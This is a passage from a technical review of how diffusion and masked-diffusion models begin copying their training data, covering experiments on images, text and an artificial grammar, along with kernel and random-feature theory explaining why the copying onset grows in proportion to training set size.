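and at the last step the whole passage is hidden. The network sees the partly hidden passage and predicts the missing characters. To write something new, it starts from a passage of masks and fills them in over many steps.

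Perfect training leads to copying here as well. If the visible characters match only one training passage, the prediction that minimises the training loss is that passage's own character at every hidden position. With 95 per cent of a 256-character passage hidden, the remaining characters, about 13, are almost always enough to identify one passage among a thousand. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) reports this effect in a masked model trained on CIFAR-10 images. When its training set was small, the model reconstructed training images well from versions with 95 per cent of their tokens hidden. The share of copies among newly generated images also rose as the training set shrank.

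Favero and colleagues trained MD4, with about 165 million parameters, on text8, a standard benchmark of Wikipedia text. Their training sets held 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 passages of 256 characters each. The largest set is about as long as a short novel, and the network had some 600 parameters per character in it.

They measured copying by matching characters. For each generated passage y, they found the training passage x with the fewest differing characters. If H(y, x) is the number of positions at which the two differ, the average match over the 1,024 generated passages is

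$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{k=1}^{1024}\min_i \frac{H(y_k, x_i)}{256}.$$

A value of 1 means every output is an exact copy. New text scores above 0 because two unrelated English passages agree at roughly one position in fourteen by chance, and the closest of many passages agrees more often. The figure is an average, so a match of 0.5 could mean that half the outputs are nearly complete copies or that all of them are half copied. The measure also compares position by position, so it would miss a long copied sentence that starts one character later than in the original.

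The held-out loss fell at first and then rose suddenly, and exact or near-exact copies of training passages appeared. One sample that Favero and colleagues print, for n = 1,024 after 524,288 steps, reproduces a training passage about Lincoln and the Republican Party with small errors such as "redublican patty". The onset of copying, again located by the gap between the losses, grew as a power of n with an exponent close to 1. Favero and colleagues know of no earlier demonstration of copying in masked text diffusion.

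### How much data supports a straight line

| Data | Training sets (n) | What marks the onset | Growth of the onset with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey faces | 128 to about 13,000 | Copy fraction leaves zero | Proportional |
| CIFAR-10 | Four from 2,048 to 16,384, and smaller ones for the fit | Gap between losses passes a threshold | Exponent close to 1 |
| LAION images | 8,192 | Losses split | Not established |
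| text8 passages | Five from 64 to 1,024 | Gap between losses passes a threshold | Exponent close to 1 |

The face experiments remain the best evidence on copying itself, because they cover a hundredfold range of n and their curves track actual copies. CIFAR-10 and text8 show that the exponent stays near 1 when the network, the optimizer and even the kind of noise change, which the face experiments could not show. Doubling n four times, as on text8, would reveal an exponent of 0.5 or 2, but it could hardly distinguish 1 from 1.1 unless the onsets were measured very precisely.

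That small difference grows over a long extrapolation. Going from 16,384 images to 16 million increases n about a thousandfold, so an exponent of 1.1 would put the onset at about twice the proportional prediction, and an exponent of 0.9 at about half. Companies train their models on far larger datasets than any of these experiments used, so applying the law to those models means extrapolating over several more powers of ten.

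### Later tests, and a possible departure in medical images

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on binary images with a GPT-style model, which writes out the pixels one after another and involves no diffusion at all. With the same 10 per cent threshold for copies, the onset followed

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.1\,n^{0.97}$$

over 34 runs. So the proportionality is not peculiar to diffusion. The timing is, however. At n = 4,096 the formula gives about 6,700 steps, while the formula for their diffusion transformers gives about 460,000. The GPT-style model then went from few copies to nothing but copies within a few thousand steps, whereas the diffusion model had not finished this change after several hundred thousand. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fresh noise in diffusion training works like data augmentation and slows both learning and copying.

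Their exponent of 1.14 for diffusion is the clearest measured departure from strict proportionality. The departure is in the safe direction, because with a larger training set copying starts slightly later than proportionality predicts. But the exponent rests on a limited range of training set sizes, since each run lasted a million steps and, by their formula, only models trained on up to about 8,000 images would start to copy in that time.

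Copying could do real harm with medical images, because a copied scan may identify a patient. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained models on data that included chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. The number of training images the models copied kept growing during training. For the X-rays, FID improved for about 33,000 steps and then fluctuated. As with faces, quality settled while copying continued to increase.

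They also varied n in two ways. First they gave every model the same number of passes, 2,000 for the brain scans and 3,000 for the X-rays. At a fixed batch size, equal passes mean equal steps per image, so if copying depended only on τ/n, the share of training images copied should not change. It fell:

| Training set | n | Training images copied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 1,000 | 143 | 14% |
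| Brain scans | 2,000 | 255 | 13% |
| Brain scans | 5,000 | 368 | 7% |
| X-rays | 5,000 | about 2,700 | 54% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | about 3,300 | 33% |
| X-rays | 20,000 | about 3,500 | 18% |

Dar and colleagues conclude that copying depends both on how often a model sees an image and on how many images there are. This could be because the onset grows faster than n, as it does for the binary images. Or the onset could grow in proportion to n, while copying spreads more slowly, or stops at a lower level, in larger sets. The face curves would fit the second explanation, since they lined up only after Bonnaire and colleagues divided each by its final value. A single measurement at the end of each run can't distinguish between these explanations.

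In the second comparison, every brain-scan model trained for 150,000 steps and every X-ray model for 100,000. The models copied an even smaller share of the largest sets, 4.2 per cent of 5,000 brain scans and 5.7 per cent of 20,000 X-rays. These figures may overstate the copying, because Dar and colleagues' detector also flagged 1.2 to 4.6 per cent of real brain scans and 3.8 to 9.5 per cent of real X-rays that the model had never seen, with higher rates when they generated more samples. The models trained on the two largest sets may therefore have copied almost nothing by then, as expected if a larger n delays the onset.

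For sound, the evidence covers only how much models copy, not when copying begins. In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) trained text-to-audio diffusion models on different amounts of AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sound clips. Copying increased as the training set shrank, as summarised in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Bralios and colleagues also found many duplicate clips in AudioCaps. Duplicates complicate any law that predicts the onset of copying from the training set size n. A model trains on a clip that occurs ten times in the set ten times as often as on a clip that occurs once, so it could start to copy the duplicated clip long before the onset predicted from n. The same tutorial notes that few developers of music models measure copying.

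## Two solvable models that explain the proportionality

In the experiments, the copying onset grows in proportion to n. Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. each solved a simplified model that offers an explanation. In both models, training quickly fits what all the examples have in common, and fits what is peculiar to one example at a speed proportional to 1/n. Both models predict the overfitting onset, not the copying onset.

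### Small eigenvalues mean slow learning

Take a model whose output is linear in the weights it trains, with a squared-error loss. The loss is then a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Along each of the bowl's axes, the loss is ½λ(a − a*)², where a is the model's current position, a* is the best position and the eigenvalue λ measures the steepness. Gradient descent with small steps moves at speed λ(a* − a), so a model that starts at zero follows

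$$a(\tau) = a^*\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}\right).$$

At τ = 1/λ, training has covered 63 per cent of the distance along a direction. By τ = 5, it has covered 99 per cent for a direction with λ = 1 but only 5 per cent for one with λ = 0.01, which needs τ = 460 to reach 99 per cent.

An eigenvalue is large when a change along its direction alters the output on many training inputs, and small when the change affects only a few. The model therefore learns smooth patterns that span the whole dataset before it learns sharp local ones. This tendency, called spectral bias, has been seen in ordinary neural networks as well as in linear models. Bonnaire and colleagues point out that the empirical score has a smooth part close to the population score and a sharp part that depends on the particular training set, so training that ends between the two learning times keeps the smooth part and leaves out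 most of the sharp one.

### A network with frozen random features

The network that Bonnaire and colleagues solve has two layers and trains only the second:

$$s_A(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\,A\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The input x has d coordinates. W is a fixed p × d matrix of random Gaussian numbers that maps x to p numbers. Applying a nonlinear function φ, here tanh, to each of these gives the p random features. Training adjusts only the matrix A, which starts at zero. The output is linear in A, so the eigenvalue argument applies exactly.

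The data are as simple as possible: n examples, each consisting of d independent Gaussian numbers. If the numbers have unit variance, the population score is −x at every noise level, so a model that generalizes only has to learn to point back towards the origin. The calculation holds the noise level t fixed, averages the loss over every possible noise, and lets n, p and d all become large while the ratios

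$$\psi_p = \frac{p}{d}, \qquad \psi_n = \frac{n}{d}$$

stay constant. Everything about the speed of training then depends on one p × p matrix,

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\xi\!\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{Wx_i(t)}{\sqrt d}\right)\phi\!\left(\frac{Wx_i(t)}{\sqrt d}\right)^{\!\top}\right].$$

The entry in row j and column k is the average product of features j and k over noisy versions of the training set. Solving the equation for A shows that the error along a direction of U with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−2Δ_tλτ/ψ_p). Leaving out the factor of 2, as the original calculation does, the model learns that direction in a time

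$$\frac{\psi_p}{\Delta_t\,\lambda}.$$

In this model, τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, divided by d², so at a fixed learning rate it is still proportional to the number of steps.

### Two groups of eigenvalues, two learning times

With many dimensions, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus a random remainder. These two parts produce two well-separated groups of eigenvalues.

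The linear part produces d large ones. All p features respond to the same d inputs, so their effects add up, and the eigenvalues are close to μ₁²ψ_p when ψ_p is large, where μ₁ measures how strongly a feature responds linearly. The training set size n does not enter. Inserting this in the formula for the learning time gives

$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx \frac{1}{\Delta_t\,\mu_1^2},$$

which depends on neither n nor p. Bonnaire and colleagues describe it as a time of order one.

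The remainder produces n small eigenvalues, as many as there are training examples. They lie between

$$s_t^2 + v_t^2\left(1-\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad s_t^2 + v_t^2\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 .$$

Here v_t² is the part of the remainder that stays the same when one adds fresh noise to an example, and s_t² is the part that changes with the noise. If p is larger than n + d, the remaining eigenvalues all equal s_t², and their directions affect neither the training loss nor the test loss. For example, with d = 100, p = 6,400 and n = 400, there are 100 large eigenvalues, 400 small ones and 5,900 that affect neither loss.

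Writing λ_min for the lower edge of the small group, the time to finish fitting it is

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\psi_p}{\Delta_t\,\lambda_{\min}}.$$

When p is much larger than n, the square root dominates and λ_min is about v_t² p/n. The p then cancels:

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{p}{d}\cdot\frac{n}{\Delta_t\,v_t^2\,p} = \frac{n}{d\,\Delta_t\,v_t^2}.$$

The factor n comes from the average in the definition of U. A pattern that occurs in only one example enters that average with weight 1/n, so its eigenvalue is of order 1/n and its learning time is of order n. A pattern that all the examples share keeps its full weight for any n.

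For tanh features at t = 0.1 with p = 64d, the large eigenvalues correspond to learning times between about 12 and 20. The formula for τ_mem gives about 2,600 when n = 4d and about 22,000 when n = 32d. Between the learning times and τ_mem, the training and test losses are nearly equal, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√ψ_n. In simulations, the error in the learned score during this period also fell as 1/√ψ_n. More data therefore makes the learned score more accurate during this period, but the model doesn't learn it any sooner.

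The network's width p cancels from the formulas because the network's definition divides the output by √p. Without that division, both learning times would fall as 1/p, much as both fell as 1/W in the U-Nets trained on faces. Either way, their ratio grows as n/d and does not depend on p, which also matches the face experiments.

Bonnaire and colleagues checked the theory by training random-feature networks with d = 100, p = 6,400 and between 400 and 3,200 examples at t = 0.1. The training and test losses separated later for larger n, and dividing the training time by the predicted τ_mem made the curves line up. The prediction also held at other noise levels and for data with other variances. Part of the derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but for unit-variance data the same equations can be derived rigorously. The theory and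 the simulations track only the losses and the error in the score, not the number of copies.

### When n approaches the number of features

Exact proportionality holds only when p is much larger than n. As n approaches p, the term (1 − √(p/n))² shrinks towards zero, and the time to fit the small group grows faster than n. The table evaluates the formula at ψ_p = 64 in units of 1/(Δ_t v_t²). In these units, the proportional law would give n/d.

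| n/d | Proportional law | Formula, neglecting s_t² | Formula with s_t² = v_t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 32 |
| 32 | 32 | 373 | 55 |

The middle column leaves out s_t², so its predictions apply only at very low noise, where s_t² is negligible. In that column, successive doublings of n multiply the time by 2.7, 3.3 and 5.8. The simulations use t = 0.1, where s_t² and v_t² are about equal for tanh features, so the last column applies. There, the same doublings multiply the time by 2.3, 2.2 and 1.7, which is close to proportional over the whole range. Bonnaire and colleagues find that when p and n are similar, the ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen grows as 1/t as the noise falls, and they leave open what this implies for the learned score.

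λ_min belongs to the slowest direction in the small group, and the group spreads out as n approaches p. Neglecting s_t² again, the group's eigenvalues range from 9 to 25 times v_t² at n = 4d, and from 1 to 9 times v_t² at n = 16d. The fastest directions then take times of 2.6 and 7.1, which is less than a threefold increase for a fourfold increase in n. So near the limit of the network's capacity, the formula describes the increasing time overfitting takes to complete, and is less informative about when it starts.

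When n exceeds p, the network can no longer represent the empirical score. A smaller gap between the losses remains, but more training does not lead to memorization. In this model, the ceiling n*(p) from the map of the face experiments is therefore the number of features. Bonnaire and colleagues also computed the gap for many combinations of n and p after training times of 1,000 and 10,000. The region of overfitting extended to larger n at the later time, as it did for the U-Nets.

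### The pull towards a single training point

The random-feature calculation depends on Gaussian data and on one particular network. Favero and colleagues obtain the same factor of n with far fewer assumptions. They consider kernel regression, in which a function K(x, y) measures how similar inputs x and y are, and training on y changes the prediction at x in proportion to K(x, y).

Kernel regression is closer to neural networks than it may sound. If a network is very wide and its weights barely move during training, a regime known as lazy training, it behaves exactly like kernel regression with

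$$K(x,y) = \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y).$$

This is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step that changes the output at y also changes the output at x.

At a low noise level σ, the smoothed training set consists of n narrow Gaussian bumps that hardly overlap. Favero and colleagues split its score in two:

$$s_{\text{emp}}(x) = s_{\text{pop}}(x) + r(x).$$

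Unlike the population score, the residual r depends on which examples are in the training set. Near a training point xᵢ, it is approximately −(x − xᵢ)/σ², the same pull towards the training point as in the two-point example. At a typical distance of σ from the point in each direction, its size is about 1/σ. A model has to learn this pull to reproduce the example.

The eigenvalues that matter for the population part belong to patterns spread over the whole data distribution. As n grows, their values on the training set converge to those on the full distribution, with an error of order 1/√n. The smallest eigenvalue needed, λ_gen, therefore approaches a constant, and τ_gen is of order 1/λ_gen. For realistic data there may be no smallest eigenvalue, because finer details of the population score have ever smaller eigenvalues. The result then holds for learning that score to any fixed accuracy.

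For the local pull, one needs a test function with the same shape. Favero and colleagues call theirs a scorelet:

$$f_{i,u}(x) = u\cdot(x-x_i)\;R\!\left(\frac{\|x-x_i\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The scorelet corresponds to one training point xᵢ and one direction u. The function R is a smooth cut-off that reduces the scorelet to zero beyond a few multiples of σ from xᵢ. Within that distance, the scorelet is positive on one side of xᵢ and negative on the other, like one component of the pull.

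How fast can kernel regression learn this shape? The relevant number is the Rayleigh quotient, the average eigenvalue over all the directions that make up the scorelet:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\displaystyle\iint f_{i,u}(x)\,K(x,y)\,f_{i,u}(y)\,p_\sigma(x)\,p_\sigma(y)\,dx\,dy}{\displaystyle\int f_{i,u}(x)^2\,p_\sigma(x)\,dx},$$

where p_σ is the density of the smoothed training set. The powers of n and σ follow in three steps.

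The denominator contains p_σ once. Only the bump around xᵢ contributes, because the scorelet vanishes elsewhere, and that bump holds 1/n of the probability. Since f² is of order σ², the denominator is of order σ²/n.

The numerator contains p_σ twice, which gives 1/n². The kernel is nearly constant over such a small region, and a constant kernel would contribute nothing, because the positive and negative halves of the scorelet cancel. What survives is the small drop in K between points a distance of about σ apart. If the kernel depends only on the distance r between its inputs and falls off near zero as

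$$K = K_0 - C\,r^{\nu} + \dots,$$

then the numerator is of order σ²·σ^ν/n².

Dividing one by the other leaves

$$\mathcal{R} \propto \frac{\sigma^{\nu}}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}} .$$

The exponent ν describes the shape of the kernel's peak at zero distance. For the tangent kernel of a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, ν is 1 and the peak is a sharp corner. For random features, ν is 2 and the peak is rounded, so the kernel has almost the same value for two very close inputs as for two identical ones. Reducing the noise tenfold makes the bound ten times longer when ν = 1 and a hundred times longer when ν = 2.

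The argument also explains why the onset does not depend on batch size. A given example appears in a batch of B examples with probability B/n and then has weight 1/B in the gradient, so its expected weight per step is 1/n for any B. At a small, fixed learning rate, a larger batch therefore includes each example more often but does not make the model fit it faster. This agrees with the full-batch runs on faces, where the onset still grew in proportion to n.

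### Why the result is a lower bound

The Rayleigh quotient is a weighted average of eigenvalues, which can differ widely. Suppose half of a scorelet's weight lies on an eigenvalue of 0.019 and half on one of 0.001. The average is 0.01, which corresponds to a learning time of 100, but the fast half takes about 53 and the slow half takes 1,000. The slowest direction always takes at least as long as the time computed from the average, so n/σ^ν is a lower bound on the time a model needs to fit the pull completely.

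A network might start to copy after learning only part of the pull. For a target shaped exactly like a scorelet, the fraction still unlearned at time τ is at least exp(−𝓡τ), because the exponential function is convex. At a tenth of the time 1/𝓡, at least 90 per cent of the pull is therefore unlearned, and at half that time at least 61 per cent. The true residual only resembles a scorelet, so these figures are a guide rather than a guarantee for real training.

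To check whether the lower bound is far too low, Favero and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8,192 ReLU units on Gaussian points in 64 dimensions, each at a single noise level. With 128 training points, the overfitting onset grew as 1/σ across noise levels, as the theory predicts for ν = 1. With the noise variance fixed at 0.032, the onset grew in proportion to the training set size n. So for these networks the bound scales correctly with σ and n, and only its constant factor is unknown.

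Further experiments relaxed these conditions. Both scalings held when the same network started from weights that allow its features to change during training. Batches of 8 gave about the same onset as batches containing all 128 points. Switching from SGD to Adam, with each at the largest learning rate at which it trained reliably, shifted the onset by a constant factor but did not change its dependence on n. These results are expected from the larger experiments, but the small set-up also confirms the dependence on noise, which the image and text runs did not measure.

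The random-feature model and the kernel bound give the same dependence on n but somewhat different dependence on noise. In the random-feature model with p much larger than n, the ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen does not depend on the noise level, because the factor Δ_t slows both kinds of learning equally. In the kernel argument, less noise mainly delays the local pull, so the safe window grows. The settings also differ, since one lets the dimension grow with n and the other keeps it fixed. The theory therefore supports proportionality to n more firmly than any particular rule about noise.

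### Repeated noise creates the slow directions

In September 2026, Urfin and colleagues extended the analysis from random features to the tangent kernels of wide networks. They attribute the slow directions to the fresh noise that diffusion training adds each time it revisits an example.

To isolate this, they give every example m noisy versions and keep those versions fixed throughout training. At m = 1, each input is paired with a single noise sample, and the task is ordinary regression on noisy labels. As m goes to infinity, the loss becomes the exact average over noise used in the random-feature calculation. Real training is close to this limit because it makes many passes over the data.

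The speeds of learning now come from the Gram matrix, which lists K for every pair of the nm noisy inputs. A direction with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about nm/(dλ). When n is proportional to d but several times larger, two groups of eigenvalues matter:

| Group | Size of eigenvalues | Learning time | Present at m = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | nm/d | order 1 | Yes |
| Memorization | m | n/d | No |

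The directions in the generalization group follow the main axes along which the data vary. Those in the memorization group contain the differences between the noises added to the same example. These differences exist only when each example has several noisy versions, which form a cluster around the clean example. The model can then learn to point towards the centre of the cluster, which is the pull towards a training point described earlier.

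Repetition makes copying possible, because without it the slow group would not exist. But the number of repetitions does not determine how late copying begins, since m cancels when one divides nm/d by an eigenvalue of order m.

The analysis also covers models that learn in several stages before they overfit. If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), the generalization group splits into k parts. The model first learns the linear part of the score, then the quadratic part, and so on up to degree k. Learning degree q takes a time of order d^(q−1), while memorization still takes n/d. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, for example, the linear part takes a time of order 1, the quadratic part 100, and memorization 1,000. Doubling n would change only the memorization time, to 2,000. So τ_gen does not depend on n for a given level of detail, but a larger training set also makes finer details learnable, and those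 take longer.

Urfin and colleagues go on to ask what the slow directions cost. Imagine training many models on different training sets and averaging their scores. The bias is the difference between this average and the population score, and the variance is the spread of the individual models around it. For n proportional to d, and with m above 1, the squared bias at the end of training does not shrink as n/d grows. With the best possible stopping time it falls as 1/n², and the variance falls as 1/n. In this model, then, collecting more data does not repair a score that training has pushed all the way to the minimum, whereas stopping in time lets the extra data count. (They derived these rates by solving their equations numerically for data that vary equally in all directions, with a penalty on large weights in place of a stopping time.)

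### Tests on faces and a U-Net

The theory assumes simple data, so Urfin and colleagues also computed the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on small greyscale CelebA faces. They used up to 3,072 faces, with eight noisy versions of each. They approximated stopping training at different points by keeping only the kernel's r directions with the largest eigenvalues and varying r.

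Samples became face-like at roughly the same r for every n. The r at which copying began grew in proportion to n, and with the smallest training sets copying began before the images looked plausible. For larger sets, the test error was lowest at r close to n. With all the directions kept, every trajectory in the example ended on its training image. The copying test was easy to fail, though, because each generation started from noise that had also been used to fit the model, so the copy fractions can't be compared with those of the U-Nets, which started from fresh noise.

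They then trained a U-Net of ordinary width on 256 faces and tracked its tangent kernel. The eigenvalues changed during training, but the two groups and the gap between them persisted while the copy fraction rose from zero to 86 per cent. In a second run, they added a penalty on large weights, with a strength equal to the n-th largest eigenvalue, which damps the slow directions below the gap. The copy fraction was still zero after 10,000 steps, compared with about 50 per cent without the penalty, and the test loss was no worse. This is the best evidence that the slow directions cause copying in a real network. Because the experiment used only one training set size, it can't show whether the onset of copying grows in proportion to that size.

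### Assumptions that real networks break

All the derivations keep the features or the kernel fixed. Real networks change their features as they train, and their ability to generate convincing images probably depends on this change. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues find three phases of training in a related kernel model. They show that if n is proportional to d and the kernel has no image structure built in, the model generates at most a Gaussian approximation of the data, with the right kind of covariance but no finer detail. Such a model could not produce a face from 1,024 examples of 1,024 pixels each, as the U-Net did. Convolution helps because it builds in the relationship between nearby pixels. The theory therefore explains why copying is slow much better than it explains why the earlier samples are good.

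Gaussian data make the separation look cleaner than it is. The variation in photographs falls off gradually from a few dominant patterns to many faint ones, so the eigenvalues for successive levels of detail can overlap. On CelebA, the generalization group contained about n eigenvalues, whereas the theory for simple data predicts d. Urfin and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason to seek more realistic models of data. The kernel bound is less affected by this problem because it requires only that the training points be far apart compared with the noise and that the population score be smooth.

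Each calculation also treats one noise level at a time, as if each level had its own model. A real diffusion model shares its weights across all noise levels, and a sampler passes through the whole range before it produces a copy or a new image. The kernel argument is therefore incomplete, because n/σ^ν grows without limit as σ goes to zero and the argument does not establish which σ determines the onset of copying.

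A natural guess is that the deciding noise level is comparable to the distance between neighbouring training points. That distance shrinks slowly as the training set grows, roughly as n^(−1/D) for data that vary in D independent ways. Substituting this distance into the bound gives an onset of order n^(1+ν/D), which grows slightly faster than n. With D = 20 and ν = 1, the exponent would be 1.05, too close to 1 to distinguish from proportional growth in the experiments on CIFAR-10 or text.

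## An artificial grammar: what a model has learned when copying begins

Stopping training before copying begins prevents copies, but it also ends learning. It is hard to judge how much a model trained on photographs has learned by then, because nobody can write down the rules for a picture of a face, and FID is only a rough overall score. Favero and colleagues therefore also trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar, where a short program can check whether each generated string is correct and whether it is a copy.

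### Strings that grow from a tree

The grammar is the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. It imitates how a picture is made of objects, objects of parts, and parts of edges. Each string starts as a single hidden symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces this symbol with s symbols one level down, more rules replace each of those, and after L rounds the bottom row is the visible string of s^L characters. Every level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Each symbol has m equally likely replacements, known as synonyms. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed.

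Here is a small grammar with L = 2, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2:

| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Top | A → de or fd; B → ee or df; C → ff or ed |
| Bottom | d → xy or zz; e → yx or xz; f → yy or zx |

Suppose the top symbol is A and chance picks fd. If f then becomes zx and d becomes xy, the string is zxxy. There are three possible top symbols and three choices between two rules, so the grammar can produce 3 × 2³ = 24 strings, out of the 81 that one could write with four letters from x, y and z. In general the number is

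$$v\,m^{(s^L-1)/(s-1)}.$$

No two symbols share a replacement, so one can check any string by working backwards from it. In zxxy, zx can only come from f, xy only from d, and fd only from A, so the string is valid. In xyzz, both halves come from d, but no symbol produces dd. The string obeys the bottom rules but breaks the top one, like a face with two well-drawn eyes that don't match. The string xxyy fails at the bottom level because no symbol produces xx. The check is exact and identifies the level at which a string goes wrong.

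### How many strings it takes to learn the rules

The hidden symbols never appear in the data, so a model has to infer them. In the small grammar, xy and zz share no letters, but both stand for d, so they occur next to the same neighbours equally often. A model that learns this pattern can treat them as one symbol and then learn patterns among such symbols, one level up.

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a data requirement in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. They calculated how strongly a visible character correlates with the group of hidden symbols that gives away the rules at level ℓ, counting from the bottom. The typical size of this correlation is (v³m^(ℓ+2))^(−1/2). With n training strings, random error in measuring it is about (v²mn)^(−1/2). The correlation stands out from the error once n reaches

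$$n^*_\ell \sim v\,m^{\ell+1}, \qquad\text{and for all the rules}\qquad n^* \sim v\,m^{L+1}.$$

Each extra level multiplies the requirement by m, because another random choice among m synonyms weakens the correlation. (The bottom level is easier than the formula suggests. A model only has to see the vm valid groups of characters, and it learns those by heart.)

For v = 16, m = 4 and L = 3, n* is 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096. With s = 2, this grammar has 262,144 valid strings, so a model should be able to learn all its rules from 1/64 of them.

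The calculation assumes that a network learns a level as soon as the correlations become detectable, and experiments support this. In grammars with two levels, the number of strings that diffusion models needed before half their output obeyed the top-level rules grew as m³, as the formula predicts. The number needed by a simple clustering algorithm based on the same correlations grew in the same way. For the related task of classification, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer at a time, can learn to identify the top symbol of a string from roughly m^L examples. The proof does not cover generation.

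Learning the grammar from so few examples requires a network whose features change during training. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks in the lazy regime, where the kernel theory of copying applies, needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with string length.

### Valid strings, new or copied

In their main runs, Favero and colleagues used the grammar with n* = 4,096, whose strings have eight characters, and training sets of 256 to 16,384 strings. The network had about 0.4 billion parameters, some 3,000 for every character in the largest set, so it had ample room to store the whole set. The noise replaced characters with random ones instead of hiding them. They trained with Adam in batches of 32, and at each checkpoint they generated 1,024 strings and checked them for errors and copies.

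The number of steps before copying began was again proportional to n. With 256 or 1,024 training strings, the error rate fell only when copying began, because the model was then reproducing valid training strings. With 4,096 or 16,384 strings, the error rate fell below 15 per cent after about 4,096 steps, before copying began. This is good evidence that these models had learned the top-level rules. Only 64 of the 256 possible pairs of symbols are valid at each level, so a model that knew the two lower levels and guessed at the top would be wrong 75 per cent of the time.

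A model could also produce valid strings while using only a few of the grammar's rules. Favero and colleagues checked for this in the model trained on 16,384 strings, which they stopped at 32,768 steps, or 64 passes through the training set. The model used all the rules about equally often, and its use of one rule was nearly independent of its use of another, as in the grammar.

The grammar is small enough that a model can generate training strings without copying them. The 16,384 training strings make up a sixteenth of all valid strings, so even a perfect model that had never seen them would generate one of them about 6 per cent of the time. For this training set, copying therefore begins when the copy fraction rises above that level.

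### Rules that the model never learns

A deeper grammar shows what happens when there is enough data to learn only some of its levels. It has v = 16, m = 3, s = 2 and L = 5, so each string has 32 characters. By the formula, learning the five levels requires 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 strings, from the bottom up. Favero and colleagues trained on 1,024 strings, enough for only the bottom two levels.

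Errors in the two lowest levels fell one after the other, well before copying began. The third level is borderline by the formula. Errors in the fourth and fifth levels became rare only when the copy fraction rose, so the model never learned those rules. Chance matches don't contribute to the copy fraction, since the grammar has about 10¹⁶ valid strings.

Favero and colleagues call this partial generalization, meaning that the output is new and locally correct but does not fit together as a whole. Stopping at this point can leave very few fully valid strings. If a model has learned the three lowest levels perfectly and guesses at the other two, it has to get three pairs of symbols right, each with a probability of 3/16, so only about one string in 150 would be fully valid. Training for longer makes the strings valid, but they are then copies of the training data.

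Before copying begins, the model seems to learn the grammar rather than its own training strings. Two models trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings gave similar predictions until copying began, and then diverged. The separation is imperfect, though. Wang and colleagues found that new, valid samples drifted closer to the training set before the copying onset. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, models trained on strings from this kind of grammar copied fragments before whole strings, starting with the most common fragments.

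Models trained on real data also appear to learn local patterns first. In the earlier paper by Favero and colleagues, a text model that had trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) produced a jumble of words. After a billion tokens it put words together locally but could not write coherent sentences, and after ten billion its text stayed coherent over longer stretches. An image model trained on ImageNet produced textures first, then vague coloured regions, then object-like parts, and only later whole scenes. The text model made a single pass through its data, and the image model was still in its first pass when the parts appeared. These runs therefore show the order in which the models learned, but not how much a model would learn from a small training set.

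### A map of training time and training set size

Favero and colleagues summarise the grammar experiments in a phase diagram that plots training set size n against training steps τ, for a network large enough to copy everything. The earlier diagram by Bonnaire and colleagues plotted training set size against network size.

One boundary is the copying onset, which rises in proportion to n. The others mark the steps at which the model learns each level of rules. Learning level ℓ takes a number of steps proportional to n*_ℓ, which depends on the grammar and not on n, provided that n is large enough for that level. A training run keeps n fixed while τ increases, and so passes through these regions:

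| Training set | Before the copying onset | After it |
|---|---|---|
| n below n* | Partial generalization only | Copies |
| n above n* | Partial, then full generalization | Copies |

No amount of training leads to full generalization when n is below n*, but above that threshold the period of full generalization lengthens as n grows. Favero and colleagues expect the progression between levels to be smoother in natural data.

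A model trained on too few strings may fail for either of two reasons. The training set may contain too little information to reveal the deeper rules, as the calculation of n* implies, or it may contain enough, but copying begins before the model has learned them. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation for the binary images whose harder rules their models failed to learn from small training sets. A method that delayed copying without adding data would help only in the second case. Raising n both adds information and delays copying, so neither set of experiments can separate the two explanations.

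In all the grammar runs, stopping before the onset of copying keeps copies to the number expected by chance. The quality of the resulting model depends on the training set size, n. The point where the losses split doesn't directly show whether the model is good, because the losses split in every run, including the one with 256 strings, which never generalizes fully.

The height of the test loss at that point is more informative. Favero and colleagues found that the loss curves for different training set sizes coincided until they split, so a model with more data reaches a lower test loss before training has to stop. A developer could train on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and compare the lowest test loss each time. If the lowest loss is still falling as data are added, the model probably has more to learn from additional data. If it has levelled off, that is weaker evidence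 that the data suffice, because in a grammar with many levels the next improvement might require m times as many examples.

### Proofs that the shape of the data comes first

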